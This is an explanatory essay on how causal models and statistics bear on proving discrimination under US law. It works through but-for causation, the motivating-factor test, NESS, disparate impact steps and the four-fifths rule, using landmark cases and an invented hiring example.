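# Causal Models as Legal Evidence of Discrimination

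## What are disparate treatment, disparate impact and a causal model?

Discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, landlords, schools and others to disadvantage people on the basis of protected characteristics, such as race, sex or age. Most disputes are about causes. A rejected applicant has to show that race or sex played a part in the rejection, or that one of the employer's rules produced a gap between groups. Statisticians and computer scientists study the same kind of question with causal models. A causal model is an explicit statement of which variables affect which, and an analyst can use it to work out what would happen if one of them changed. It helps a court only if it answers the question the court has to decide.

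### Two kinds of claim

US law recognises two main kinds of discrimination claim, and the best-known cases of both are about employment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, codified in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, makes it unlawful to refuse to hire someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Treating a person worse for one of these reasons is disparate treatment.

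Ida Phillips's case is a clear example. In 1966 Martin Marietta told her that it was not accepting job applications from women with pre-school-age children, although it employed men who had them. Its answer would have been different if she had been a father with children of the same age. The trial court saw no question of bias against women as such, because 75 to 80% of the people hired for the job were women. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), holding that Title VII did not permit one hiring policy for mothers of young children and another for fathers.

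Disparate impact concerns rules that are the same for everyone. The founding case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Until 1965, Duke Power let Black employees at a North Carolina generating station work only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other departments. When the company dropped that restriction, it began to require a high school diploma for transfer out of Labor. On the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted to work outside Labor. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white and 6% of Black test-takers passed a set of tests that included these two.

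Duke Power had never seriously studied whether the diploma or the tests predicted good work, and white employees who met neither requirement still did the jobs satisfactorily. The court of appeals had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court did not dispute this, and noted that the company was paying two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. It still struck down both requirements, reasoning that good intent does not justify a requirement that excludes Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers and has no demonstrated connection to the job.

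Intent is the first difference between disparate treatment and disparate impact. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court called proof of a discriminatory motive critical to disparate treatment, though a court can sometimes infer the motive from the difference in treatment alone. A disparate impact claim does not require proof of motive. The same facts may support both claims.

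The doctrines also differ in what a court examines. A treatment case usually concerns a decision about one person, so an employer that rejected a woman because of her sex can't defend itself by showing that it hired many other women. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court again read Title VII as focused on individuals rather than groups, according to the Congressional Research Service. An impact case concerns a practice, such as requiring a diploma, and its effect on one group compared with another. Some treatment cases also concern groups. *Teamsters* involved a pattern of decisions at a trucking company, where 8 of the 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black and 5 had Spanish surnames. The government had to prove that discrimination was the company's regular practice, and it did so with these figures and testimony about more than 40 specific incidents.

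An employer accused of disparate treatment usually replies that it had some other reason. If it did rely on religion, sex or national origin, the U.S. Code allows a narrow defence that the characteristic is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning one reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. (The justices sent Phillips's case back to the lower courts for evidence on this point.) No such defence exists for race or color. Business necessity is not a defence to intentional discrimination, but it is the main defence to a disparate impact claim. The employer can defeat such a claim by proving that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity, or that it does not cause the gap. Even if the practice is justified, the employer can lose by refusing a less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller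 gap.

European Union and British law make a similar distinction between direct discrimination, which is closest to disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination, which is closest to disparate impact.

Congress wrote the disparate impact claim into Title VII in 1991, but the US government now disputes it. According to Morenoff (2026), an opinion released by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel on June 9, 2026 holds that the *Griggs* reading of Title VII exceeded federal power under the Constitution. The office mainly objects that liability for statistical gaps pushes employers into race-conscious hiring to avoid sanctions, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*. The opinion does not bind the courts, and workers can still bring these claims, but it makes government enforcement less likely. An executive order of April 2025 had already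 directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

### Who has to prove what

The usual standard of proof in a US civil case is the "preponderance of the evidence", which the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont's jury instruction *Burden of Proof* explains as "more likely than not". If the evidence is equally balanced, the party with the burden of proof loses. The U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute about overtime pay, confirmed that this standard is the default because it lets both sides share the risk of error about equally. The workers had asked for a stricter standard against employers, partly because employers control much of the evidence. The Court replied that employers also control much of the evidence in Title VII cases, where the ordinary standard applies.

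The standard concerns how sure the judge or jury must be, not the size of an effect. A judge who is 60% sure that a rule widened a gap by two points has found that the rule widened the gap.

A claimant begins with a prima facie case, the first showing that obliges the other side to answer. In a treatment case, under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas Dept. of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the employer must then present admissible evidence of its reasons but does not have to prove that they were the real ones. The Court said that the burden of proving intentional discrimination "remains at all times with the plaintiff". In an impact case, the claimant must prove that a particular practice causes the disparity, and the burden of proof then shifts to the employer to justify the practice. If the evidence is evenly split, the employer therefore wins a dispute over why it rejected someone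 but loses one over whether the job requires a test that causes a disparity.

US courts sometimes interpret "because of" to require a but-for cause, without which the outcome would not have happened, and sometimes to require only a motivating factor, which played a part in the outcome.

Few employers admit to a discriminatory motive, so claimants often rely on comparisons with people in the same position. A guide for machine learning researchers from the Stanford AI Lab repeats an official example in which a company's agreement with its union requires the dismissal of any employee charged with stealing company property. The company dismisses a Black employee on that charge, which appears to follow the rule, but it had only suspended white employees facing the same charge. The guide adds that statistics can support such a claim but will not normally prove an individual case on their own.

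### An invented employer

A made-up example shows why. Two groups, A and B, each send 1,000 applicants to one employer. Sixty percent of the applicants from group A and 30% of those from group B hold a professional certificate.

| Applicants | Number | Hired | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, with certificate | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| Group A, without certificate | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| **Group A, all** | **1,000** | **380** | **38%** |
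| Group B, with certificate | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Group B, without certificate | 700 | 70 | 10% |
| **Group B, all** | **1,000** | **190** | **19%** |

By itself, the gap of 19 percentage points shows only that applicants from group B did worse. A manager may have marked them down for belonging to B, which would be disparate treatment. Or the employer may prefer people with the certificate, in which case the dispute resembles *Griggs* and depends on whether the job requires the certificate. Both could be true. Something outside the table, such as years of experience, may also account for part of the gap.

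### Graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

Anyone who uses a causal model to interpret the figures has to state which of these explanations they have in mind. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes the most common kind, computer scientist Judea Pearl's structural causal model. It consists of the variables the model explains, the outside factors it takes as given, an equation for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the outside factors. For the invented employer, the equation for hiring would determine whether an applicant is "hired" or "not hired" from their group, their certificate and all unrecorded factors.

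A causal graph is the same model as a drawing. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first is a direct cause of the second. Here one arrow might run from group to hiring, another from group to certificate and a third from certificate to hiring. Leaving an arrow out is a substantive claim. Without the arrow from group to hiring, the graph amounts to an assertion that the employer never reacts to group as such. (A second tradition, the potential outcomes framework, estimates the effect of a treatment without assuming that anyone has the full graph. Carey and Wu regard the two as logically equivalent.)

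In this graph the certificate is a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. The justices in *Griggs* described such a chain. Segregated schools had given Black workers an inferior education, and the diploma and test requirements made that education a barrier to the better jobs.

A confounder is a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) gives the example of a hiring system that people suspect of favouring conservatives. Suppose that richer candidates tend to be more conservative and to have attended better universities, which the system rewards. Conservatives will then be selected more often even if the system does not take politics into account, because wealth, the confounder, creates an association between political belief and hiring.

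The way someone collects the data can also create a misleading association. In another version of the example, the records come mainly from labour unions. Liberals are more likely to join a union, and getting a job also makes people more likely to join. Among the people in those records, belief and hiring will be associated even if neither affects the other. Someone who sees only the final table cannot tell either kind of association from a real effect.

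Causal models deal with this through interventions. An intervention sets a variable's value from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. On the graph, this means deleting every arrow that points into the variable, which cuts its link with any confounder. The analyst then asks how the outcome would differ under different settings of the variable. Random assignment in an experiment is a literal intervention. Binkyte and colleagues point out that nobody can assign applicants a race or a gender to see what happens to their job prospects, so researchers often have to estimate the effect from ordinary records, using the assumptions in the graph.

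Interventions are about what would happen in general, while a counterfactual is about what would have happened in one past case if one thing had been different. An example is whether a particular rejected applicant, with the same record and on the same day, would have got the job. Usually nobody can observe the answer, but the evidence in a lawsuit against iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, came unusually close to showing it. As HR Dive reported, the EEOC alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, more than 200 applicants in total. One applicant gave her real date of birth and was rejected immediately. About a day later she applied again with identical information except for a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. iTutorGroup denied the allegations and settled for $365,000, so no court had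 to weigh the evidence. But it is hard to think of an innocent explanation when the two applications differed only in the birth date and a day's delay.

### What "controlling for" a variable does

Most cases offer no second application, and the expert has only a table of past decisions. The standard tool is then regression, which fits an equation that predicts an outcome from several variables. Each variable has a number called a coefficient, which is the predicted difference in outcome between people who differ in that variable but match on the others in the equation. Analysts call this "controlling for" or "holding constant" the other variables.

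For the invented employer, a regression with group as the only variable gives the raw gap of 19 points. With the certificate added, the best-fitting equation starts from a hiring rate of 20%, adds 30 points for a certificate and subtracts 10 for belonging to group B. This reproduces all four rates in the table exactly. Among people with the same certificate status, applicants from B are therefore 10 points less likely to get the job. The group difference no longer includes the other 9 points, which came from the difference in how many people hold certificates. The share of applicants with a certificate is 30 points lower in B, each certificate adds 30 points to the hiring rate, and 30% of 30 is 9.

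Adding a confounder to a regression removes a misleading association, while adding a mediator removes part of the effect itself, even though the calculation is the same. Binkyte and colleagues illustrate this with graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants, but men and women had about the same admission rates within each department. Their graph treats the department as a mediator, with gender influencing where people applied and that choice influencing their chances of admission. The overall comparison includes that path, while the comparison within departments excludes it. Both calculations are correct, and a court can't determine which one to use from the admissions figures alone.

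Likewise, if group A's applicants had more experience at each certificate level and the employer hired on experience, a manager who never noticed anyone's group could have produced the 10 points. If the job does not need the certificate, the 9 points that the regression removed are still the kind of disparity that the Supreme Court condemned in *Griggs*.

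## What must be shown to have caused the decision in a disparate treatment case?

If a manager marks down every applicant from one group, some of them might have been rejected anyway. US statutes differ on whether those applicants can still win a discrimination claim. Most require the claimant to prove that the protected characteristic was a but-for cause of the decision, meaning that the decision would have been different without it. Title VII also lets a claimant succeed by proving that the characteristic was a motivating factor, though the remedy may then be small.

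### But-for cause

In the Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), Justice Neil Gorsuch explained that to apply the but-for test, courts "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An outcome can have several but-for causes. If one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn, the collision may depend on both mistakes. An employer therefore can't escape liability by pointing to another factor that contributed to its decision, even if that factor was more important.

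*Bostock* concerned three employers accused of firing people for being gay or transgender. One of them, Clayton County, dismissed Gerald Bostock soon after he joined a gay softball league. To show that sex was a but-for cause in such cases, Gorsuch imagined an employer that fires anyone it knows to be gay. At the office party, a model employee introduces their wife, Susan. Whether the employee keeps the job depends on the employee's sex.

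The result depends on what stays fixed when the employee's sex changes. Gorsuch changed the employee from a man to a woman but still gave the employee a wife. The employers stressed that they would treat gay men and lesbians alike, so changing sex makes no difference if sexual orientation stays fixed. The Court replied that Title VII protects individuals, so an employer that fires both a gay man and a lesbian has discriminated twice. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, objected that a man and a woman who are both attracted to men also differ in sexual orientation, so Gorsuch had changed two things. Applying the test therefore requires deciding what counts as a single change.

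The Court has read similar wording in other statutes as requiring but-for cause. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), it held that a claimant under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act must prove but-for cause, and that the burden of persuasion never shifts to the employer. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), it applied the same test to Title VII retaliation claims, which allege that an employer punished someone for opposing discrimination. *Cause and Effect in Antidiscrimination Law* (Bavli, 2021) describes this line of cases as part of a confusing patchwork.

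*Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020) concerned Section 1981, a provision dating from the Civil Rights Act of 1866 that forbids race discrimination in contracts. A Black-owned media company alleged that Comcast had refused to carry its channels because of race. The Court held unanimously that the claimant must show but-for cause and that this burden stays the same throughout the lawsuit, as National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock* explains. A claimant therefore can't start with a weaker theory of causation and look for evidence of but-for cause later.

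*Bostock* makes clear that "one" but-for cause is enough, although the opinion in *Gross* referred to "the" but-for cause, which might suggest that age had to be the only cause.

### Title VII's motivating factor

Ann Hopkins's case shows why Congress added a weaker test to Title VII. When she was a candidate for partnership at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, some partners complained that she was harsh with staff. Others commented on her femininity, and one advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), six justices agreed that once a claimant had shown that sex played a motivating or substantial part in the decision, the employer had to prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. An employer that proved this escaped all liability.

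Congress changed the second half of that rule in 1991. A claimant now establishes a violation by showing that race, color, religion, sex or national origin was a motivating factor, even if other factors also motivated the employer. Under the same-decision rule, but-for causation affects only the remedy, and the employer has the burden of proof. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the claimant can't get damages, back pay, a job or a promotion, but the court can still declare that the employer broke the law, grant some kinds of injunction and award certain legal fees.

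| Claim | Required causal link |
|---|---|
| Title VII, discrimination | Motivating factor, with limited remedies if the employer proves the same decision; but-for cause also suffices |
| Title VII, retaliation | But-for cause |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | But-for cause |
| Section 1981, race discrimination in contracts | But-for cause |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Courts of appeals disagree |

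A separate rule applies to age claims by federal employees. Under *Babb v. Wilkie* (2020), they can prove a violation by showing that age played any part in how the government reached its decision, but to obtain reinstatement or back pay, they must show that age was a but-for cause of the decision itself.

Scholars disagree about whether the but-for test is good for claimants. *The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law* supports the test as a return to the factual question of whether someone would have fared differently, after decades of courts building up technical rules that defeated claims. Bavli thinks the test gives the wrong answer in a large class of cases.

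### When two reasons would each have been enough

In Bavli's main example, a racist employer who prefers white workers rejects a Black applicant. A white candidate who has trained for the job for years has also applied, and any employer would have chosen that person. The Black applicant would still have lost without the racism, and the racism would have been enough without the stronger rival. Neither the racism nor the rival is therefore a but-for cause, although the applicant plainly lost for at least one of these reasons.

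Tort lawyers know the problem as two fires that merge and burn down a lodge, when either alone would have destroyed it. Bavli sets out the possible outcomes of the two fires in a grid, and the same can be done for the applicant:

| | Employer not biased | Employer biased |
|---|---|---|
| **No stronger rival** | Hired | Rejected |
| **Stronger rival** | Rejected | Rejected |

The but-for test compares the two cells in the bottom row, because the stronger rival did apply. The applicant is rejected in both, so bias makes no difference. Bavli argues that people who call the bias a cause are also thinking of the top row, where the stronger rival does not apply and the applicant is rejected only if there is bias. If a rejection counts as 1 and a hire as 0, the average across both rows is 1 with bias and 0.5 without it, so the average effect of bias is 0.5.

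To turn this into a legal test, Bavli borrows the "necessary element of a sufficient set", or NESS, from the tort scholar Richard Wright. A factor is a cause under NESS if it belongs to a set of conditions that were all present and were together enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without that factor. The employer's bias meets this test. Suppose instead that there are three fires, any two of which would destroy the lodge. None is a but-for cause, since the other two would have destroyed the lodge anyway, but each is a cause under NESS because it is a necessary member of a sufficient pair.

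Bavli prefers this to the motivating-factor test, which does not define what it means for bias to play a part in a decision it did not change. Suppose an interviewer hiring a driver for a delivery company thinks briefly of an antisemitic stereotype, then rejects a Jewish applicant who has no driving licence. One jury might call the stereotype a motivating factor and another might not.

The NESS test does not solve that case by itself either. If the employer's prejudice was strong enough to rule out any Jewish applicant, it was a sufficient reason for the rejection, even though the missing licence was another. Bavli separately requires the claimant to have the minimum qualifications for the job, and relies partly on the damages stage to prevent windfalls. These additions do much to limit liability. Statutes that the Supreme Court has read as requiring but-for cause also leave little room for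 NESS. *Causation in Civil Rights Legislation* (Bavli 2021) therefore proposes that Congress amend the civil rights statutes, and offers a "fortified" NESS test for courts and legislatures to adopt.

### Inferring intent

Under any of these tests, a claimant needs evidence of what the employer was reacting to. The usual method comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic, had been laid off by an aircraft manufacturer. When the company later advertised for mechanics, he applied and it rejected him, citing his part in a protest that used cars to block the roads to its plant.

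The Supreme Court set out three steps. The claimant first makes a prima facie case. For Green, this meant showing that he belonged to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified for an open job, that the company rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for the rejection. Finally, the claimant can try to show that this reason was a pretext. Green could, for example, offer evidence that the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something comparably serious.

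This is reasoning by elimination. The prima facie case rules out two common innocent explanations, that the applicant was unqualified and that there was no vacancy. The employer must then give a specific reason for its decision. If that reason proves false, discrimination may be the best explanation left, though an employer may also lie to hide incompetence or favouritism. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Court held that a factfinder who disbelieves the employer may find discrimination but is not required to.

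Some appeals courts had made the first step harder for members of majority groups. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, worked for Ohio's youth prison agency. The agency gave a lesbian woman a management job that Ames wanted, demoted Ames and gave her old position to a gay man. The lower courts rejected her claim because she had no evidence of "background circumstances" suggesting that the agency was one of the unusual employers that discriminate against the majority. In *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down that requirement and held that the standard of proof is the same for everyone. It sent the case back without deciding whether the agency had discriminated against Ames.

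In *Ames*, Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Gorsuch, attacked the whole *McDonnell Douglas* framework, partly over causation. The framework's third step requires the claimant to show that the employer's stated reason was not its true one. Under the motivating-factor provision, however, a claimant can win even if the stated reason was genuine, provided that race or sex also played a part. The Court has long treated the framework as unsuitable for mixed-motive cases, but Thomas pointed out that nothing in Title VII requires courts to sort claims into single-motive and mixed-motive types.

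He also thought the framework demanded too much at summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can end a case without a trial if the facts are not genuinely disputed. *Stripping Title VII Down to Its Bare Essentials* (2025) predicts that without the framework, far fewer cases would end at that stage and more would settle or go to trial.

The Supreme Court has so far declined to reconsider the *McDonnell Douglas* test. In January 2026 it declined to hear *Licinio v. New York* (Employment Law Worldview, *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation*, 2026). It has also refused to hear the case of a Black career counselor whose petition raised the issue (Law360, *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*). Two more petitions were on the justices' list in late September 2026 (Law360, *Justices Get Chance To Tackle Growing Criticism Of Bias Test*). In one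 of them, William Shelton also asks whether a claimant must disprove the employer's reason when an action can have more than one motivating factor (Barnes & Thornburg, *Potential Castaway Part 2 The McDonnell Douglas Doctrine*). The Fourth and Tenth Circuits have relaxed the pretext step in some cases (Bloomberg Government, *Top Workplace Discrimination Cases for Lawyers to Track in 2026*).

### The probability of necessity

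In causal models, the probability of necessity corresponds closely to but-for cause. It is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. For an applicant from group B whom the invented employer rejected, it is the probability that the employer would have hired the same applicant if they had belonged to group A.

The phrase "as an A" needs a precise meaning. Greiner's *Causal Inference in Civil Rights Litigation* (2008) likens the potential outcomes framework to but-for causation with more attention to time, and Bavli suggests measuring time from when the employer first perceives the characteristic. On that approach, "as an A" means that the manager sees the same application but believes it comes from a member of A.

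Among people with a certificate, the employer hired 50% of A applicants and 40% of B applicants. Nobody can observe how the manager would have treated the same person both ways, but each applicant must belong to one of four types:

| Result if seen as A | Result if seen as B | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | Hired | *h* |
| Hired | Rejected | *a* |
| Rejected | Hired | *b* |
| Rejected | Rejected | *r* |

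Now assume that group membership is unconfounded within certificate status, meaning that certificate holders from A and B have the same mix of the four types, so they do not differ in experience or anything else that would change the result. The A applicants' hiring rate then gives *h* + *a* = 0.5, and the B applicants' rate gives *h* + *b* = 0.4. The rejected B applicants are those in *a* and *r*, so *a* + *r* = 0.6, and the probability of necessity is *a* divided by 0.6.

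The value of *a* depends on *h*, the share of people who would have succeeded either way, which the figures do not determine. If *h* is 0.4, the highest it could be, *a* is 0.1, and if *h* is zero, *a* is 0.5. The probability of necessity is therefore between (0.5 − 0.4)/0.6 = 17% and 0.5/0.6 = 83%. Of the 180 rejected B applicants with certificates, between 30 and 150 would have been hired if they had been A applicants. For rejected B applicants without certificates, the hiring rates of 20% and 10% give a range from 0.1/0.9 = 11% to 0.2/0.9 = 22%. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published general bounds of this kind in 2000.

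The width of these ranges has nothing to do with sample size. A million applicants with the same hiring rates would leave them unchanged.

A claimant who has to prove but-for cause on the balance of probabilities must show a probability above 50%. Applicants without a certificate fall short even at the top of their range. For those with one, the range is 17% to 83%, so the hiring figures don't show which side of 50% the probability is on, and the party with the burden of proof loses. In an ordinary but-for claim, that party is the applicant. If the applicant has already proved that group was a motivating factor, the employer has the burden of showing that it would have rejected the applicant anyway. The probability of that is also between 17% and 83% for certificate holders. For the others it is between 78% and 89%, which would be enough for the employer.

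An analyst might add the assumption that nobody is harmed by being in A. This is reasonable if the manager's only reaction to group is to mark down B applicants, and doubtful if some interviewers favour them. It sets *b* to zero and reduces each range to its lowest value, 17% with a certificate and 11% without. Although the assumption rules out any bias in the claimants' favour, it defeats their individual but-for claims. The employer would have denied jobs to exactly 100 people because of their group, 30 with certificates and 70 without, but none of the 810 rejected B applicants could show from these figures that they were probably one of them.

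The problem persists even if the discrimination is total. If the employer had hired half of A's certificate holders and none of B's, each rejected B applicant with a certificate would have had a 50% chance of being hired as a member of A, which is not "more likely than not". For a more selective job, the chance would be lower. If hiring rates were the only evidence, such an employer would defeat every individual but-for claim, even if it had never hired anyone from B.

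Evidence about the individual can change this. Suppose that among applicants with the same qualifications as a rejected B applicant, 90% of A applicants and 40% of B applicants got the job. Again assuming no confounding, the lower bound would be (0.9 − 0.4)/0.6 ≈ 83%. NESS requires different evidence. If an applicant would have been rejected even without bias, a court would have to know whether bias alone would also have been enough for rejection, and hiring rates don't show that.

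### From the group to the individual

In some of these cases, courts change who has to prove what. In *Teamsters*, which involved a trucking company with very few Black or Hispanic long-distance drivers, the Supreme Court divided pattern-or-practice suits into two phases. In the first, the government has to prove that discrimination was the company's regular practice, but not that each person affected was a victim of it. If the government succeeds, the court can order the company to stop.

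Courts decide individual remedies in the second phase. The Court reasoned that if a company regularly discriminated, any particular rejection during that time was probably part of the practice. Each rejected applicant therefore starts with a presumption in their favour, and the company has to prove that it rejected that person for a lawful reason, such as choosing someone better qualified. People who never applied can also recover if they prove that they would have applied if the company's reputation for discrimination had not deterred them.

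This would reverse the result for the invented employer. If the government proved a pattern against B, all 810 rejected applicants could claim the presumption, although under the no-harm assumption only 100 of them lost a job through discrimination. The employer would have to rebut the claims one by one. Someone suing alone generally can't use this method of proof. In *Chin v. Port Authority of New York & New Jersey* (2012), the Second Circuit confined it to government suits and class actions.

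In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court also rejected a plan to replace the individual hearings by trying a sample of the women's claims and using the results to calculate back pay for the rest. Some courts, however, accept probabilities when they cannot identify the victims. In *Dougherty v. Barry* (1989), eight firefighters had competed for two promotions. The D.C. Circuit held that they should share the value of two promotions, since at most two of them could have been promoted.

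The Court's best-known refusal to reason from a group to an individual came in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Georgia had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer during a robbery. He argued that race had influenced the sentence, violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and relied on a study by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth.

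The researchers examined more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s and collected data on some 230 non-racial variables that might explain the sentences. Defendants charged with killing white people received death sentences in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for those charged with killing Black people. After the researchers controlled for 39 non-racial variables, the odds of a death sentence were still 4.3 times as high if the victim was white. The defendant's race made much less difference.

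The trial court had found serious flaws in the study. The Supreme Court assumed the study was valid but still ruled against McCleskey, five to four, because he had not proved that the decision-makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. The majority acknowledged that the Court had accepted statistics as proof of intent in jury selection and Title VII cases, but considered those cases different because they involved fewer decision-makers and fewer relevant factors, and because the decision-maker could explain the disparity. By contrast, each death sentence came from a different jury weighing many features of one crime. The Court also required "exceptionally clear proof" before inferring that someone had abused the discretion on which criminal justice depends.

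In his dissent, Justice William Brennan in effect calculated the probability of necessity. In cases about as serious as McCleskey's, 34% of defendants with white victims received a death sentence, compared with 14% of those with Black victims. Dividing the difference by 34% gives 59%, and Brennan concluded that almost six in ten defendants like McCleskey would have escaped a death sentence if their victims had been Black. If no confounding remained among those cases, 59% is the lower bound on the probability of necessity. The bound can exceed 50% here because death sentences were uncommon enough for their rate to more than double, which is impossible for an outcome as common as rejection in the hiring example. The majority assumed that the study was valid, so it did not need to dispute the calculation. It required evidence about the prosecutor and jurors in McCleskey's case and did not accept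 a probability drawn from other defendants' cases as a substitute.

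## What must be shown to have caused the disparity in a disparate impact case?

In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff must show that the employer's practice caused the gap between groups. A court doesn't have to imagine a Black applicant as a white one, or work out why the employer adopted the practice. In a causal model of such a case, the intervention changes the employer's practice and leaves everyone's race and sex unchanged.

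Suppose the invented employer ignored the certificate but still hired 570 people, and still hired A applicants at a rate 10 points higher than B applicants with the same certificate status. It would then hire 33.5% of A applicants and 23.5% of B applicants, instead of 38% and 19%. The gap would fall from 19 points to 10, so the preference for certificates caused 9 of the 19 points. A claimant who challenges that preference can't attribute the other 10 to it.

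### The three steps

In the first of three steps under the 1991 provision, 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k), the claimant must demonstrate that the employer uses a particular practice that causes a disparate impact. To "demonstrate" means both to produce evidence and to persuade the court. A claimant who challenges several practices must do this for each one. An employer that proves a specific practice does not cause the disparity need not justify that practice.

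An employer can't defend a step in its selection process that causes a disparity by pointing to a good overall result. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state chose supervisors in stages, starting with a written examination that 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed. It then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court still let Black employees who had failed the examination challenge it, because failing had excluded them from promotion regardless of how other Black candidates fared.

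Practices that work together are harder to assess one by one. Alabama required its prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. According to the figures in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the height rule would exclude 33.3% of American women, the weight rule 22.3%, and the two together 41.1%. The separate figures add up to more than the total because 14.5% of women fail both requirements. Dropping only the height rule would make another 18.8% of women eligible, and dropping only the weight rule would add 7.8%. Neither change would help the women who fail both. As with the two fires, a strict one-at-a-time test would therefore count neither rule as a cause of their exclusion.

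Under an exception in the statute, a court may treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if the claimant proves that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". Proving that separating them would be inconvenient is not enough. An interpretive memorandum, the only legislative history that Congress allows courts to use on this point, gives Alabama's height and weight rules as an example of requirements that a court can analyse together, since both were meant to measure strength. The exception may also cover a manager who reads an application, holds an interview and forms a single impression without scoring the parts.

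Once the claimant has proved causation, the employer must demonstrate that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. The statute defines neither phrase. *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999) concerned a running test for transit police in Philadelphia. The Third Circuit required the employer to show that its cut-off measured the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully, though other courts have accepted less.

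In 1978, federal agencies described ways to prove that a test is job-related in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. An employer can show that scores predict performance at work, that the test is a sample of the work itself, or that it measures a trait that matters for the job. These all concern the link between the test and the job, so an employer can concede that its test caused the whole disparity and still win.

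At the third step, the claimant can still succeed by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The invented employer might, for example, accept two years of relevant experience in place of the certificate. The claimant would have to show that this served the employer's purpose and produced a smaller gap, which again means comparing results under two rules. (With software, an analyst can sometimes rerun old applications under the second rule.)

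### Measuring the gap

The Uniform Guidelines also contain the best-known measure of a disparity, the four-fifths rule. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. The invented employer's ratio is 19/38, or 50%, well below the 80% threshold.

The ratio measures the size of the gap but doesn't identify its cause. Finding the cause is easier for a pass-or-fail requirement, because an analyst can calculate the ratio for that requirement alone. In *Griggs*, the ratio for the diploma rule was 35%, based on census figures, and it was clear how the rule excluded people without diplomas. When an employer weighs a certificate along with other factors, an analyst has to estimate how much of the gap the certificate accounts for.

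A test of statistical significance estimates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if group membership made no difference to selection. Analysts usually express the result in standard deviations, and chance would produce a gap of at least two standard deviations about 5% of the time. In *Castaneda v. Partida* and *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, both decided in 1977, the Supreme Court indicated that differences of more than two or three standard deviations make chance a doubtful explanation.

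| Applicants from each group | Hired from A | Hired from B | Ratio of rates | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 190 | 50% | 9.4 |
| 10,000 | 3,800 | 3,600 | 95% | 2.9 |

The employer in the first row fails the four-fifths rule, but if it had picked six of its 20 applicants at random, the split would have been at least this uneven 63% of the time. The employer in the last row passes the rule, but its gap is probably not due to chance. The guidelines allow for both situations, and courts have never treated 80% as a fixed boundary. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), about 1.3% of Black police officers and just under 0.3% of white officers had tested positive for cocaine in a hair test. Their passing rates differed by only about one percentage point, but the First Circuit held that the Black officers had proved a prima facie case because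 the difference was statistically significant.

Statistical significance doesn't rule out confounders. The hypothetical employer's gap of 9.4 standard deviations is too large to attribute to chance, but an unrecorded difference in experience could have produced it.

### From *Wards Cove* to robust causality

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to link a disparity to a specific employment practice. Most production-line workers at an Alaskan salmon company were nonwhite, while most workers in its other, better jobs were white. The court of appeals had accepted that comparison as a prima facie case. The Supreme Court reversed, fearing that employers would adopt racial quotas to avoid being sued over such figures. The workers had complained of nepotism, separate hiring channels and several other practices, and the Court required them to show which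 of these had produced the disparity.

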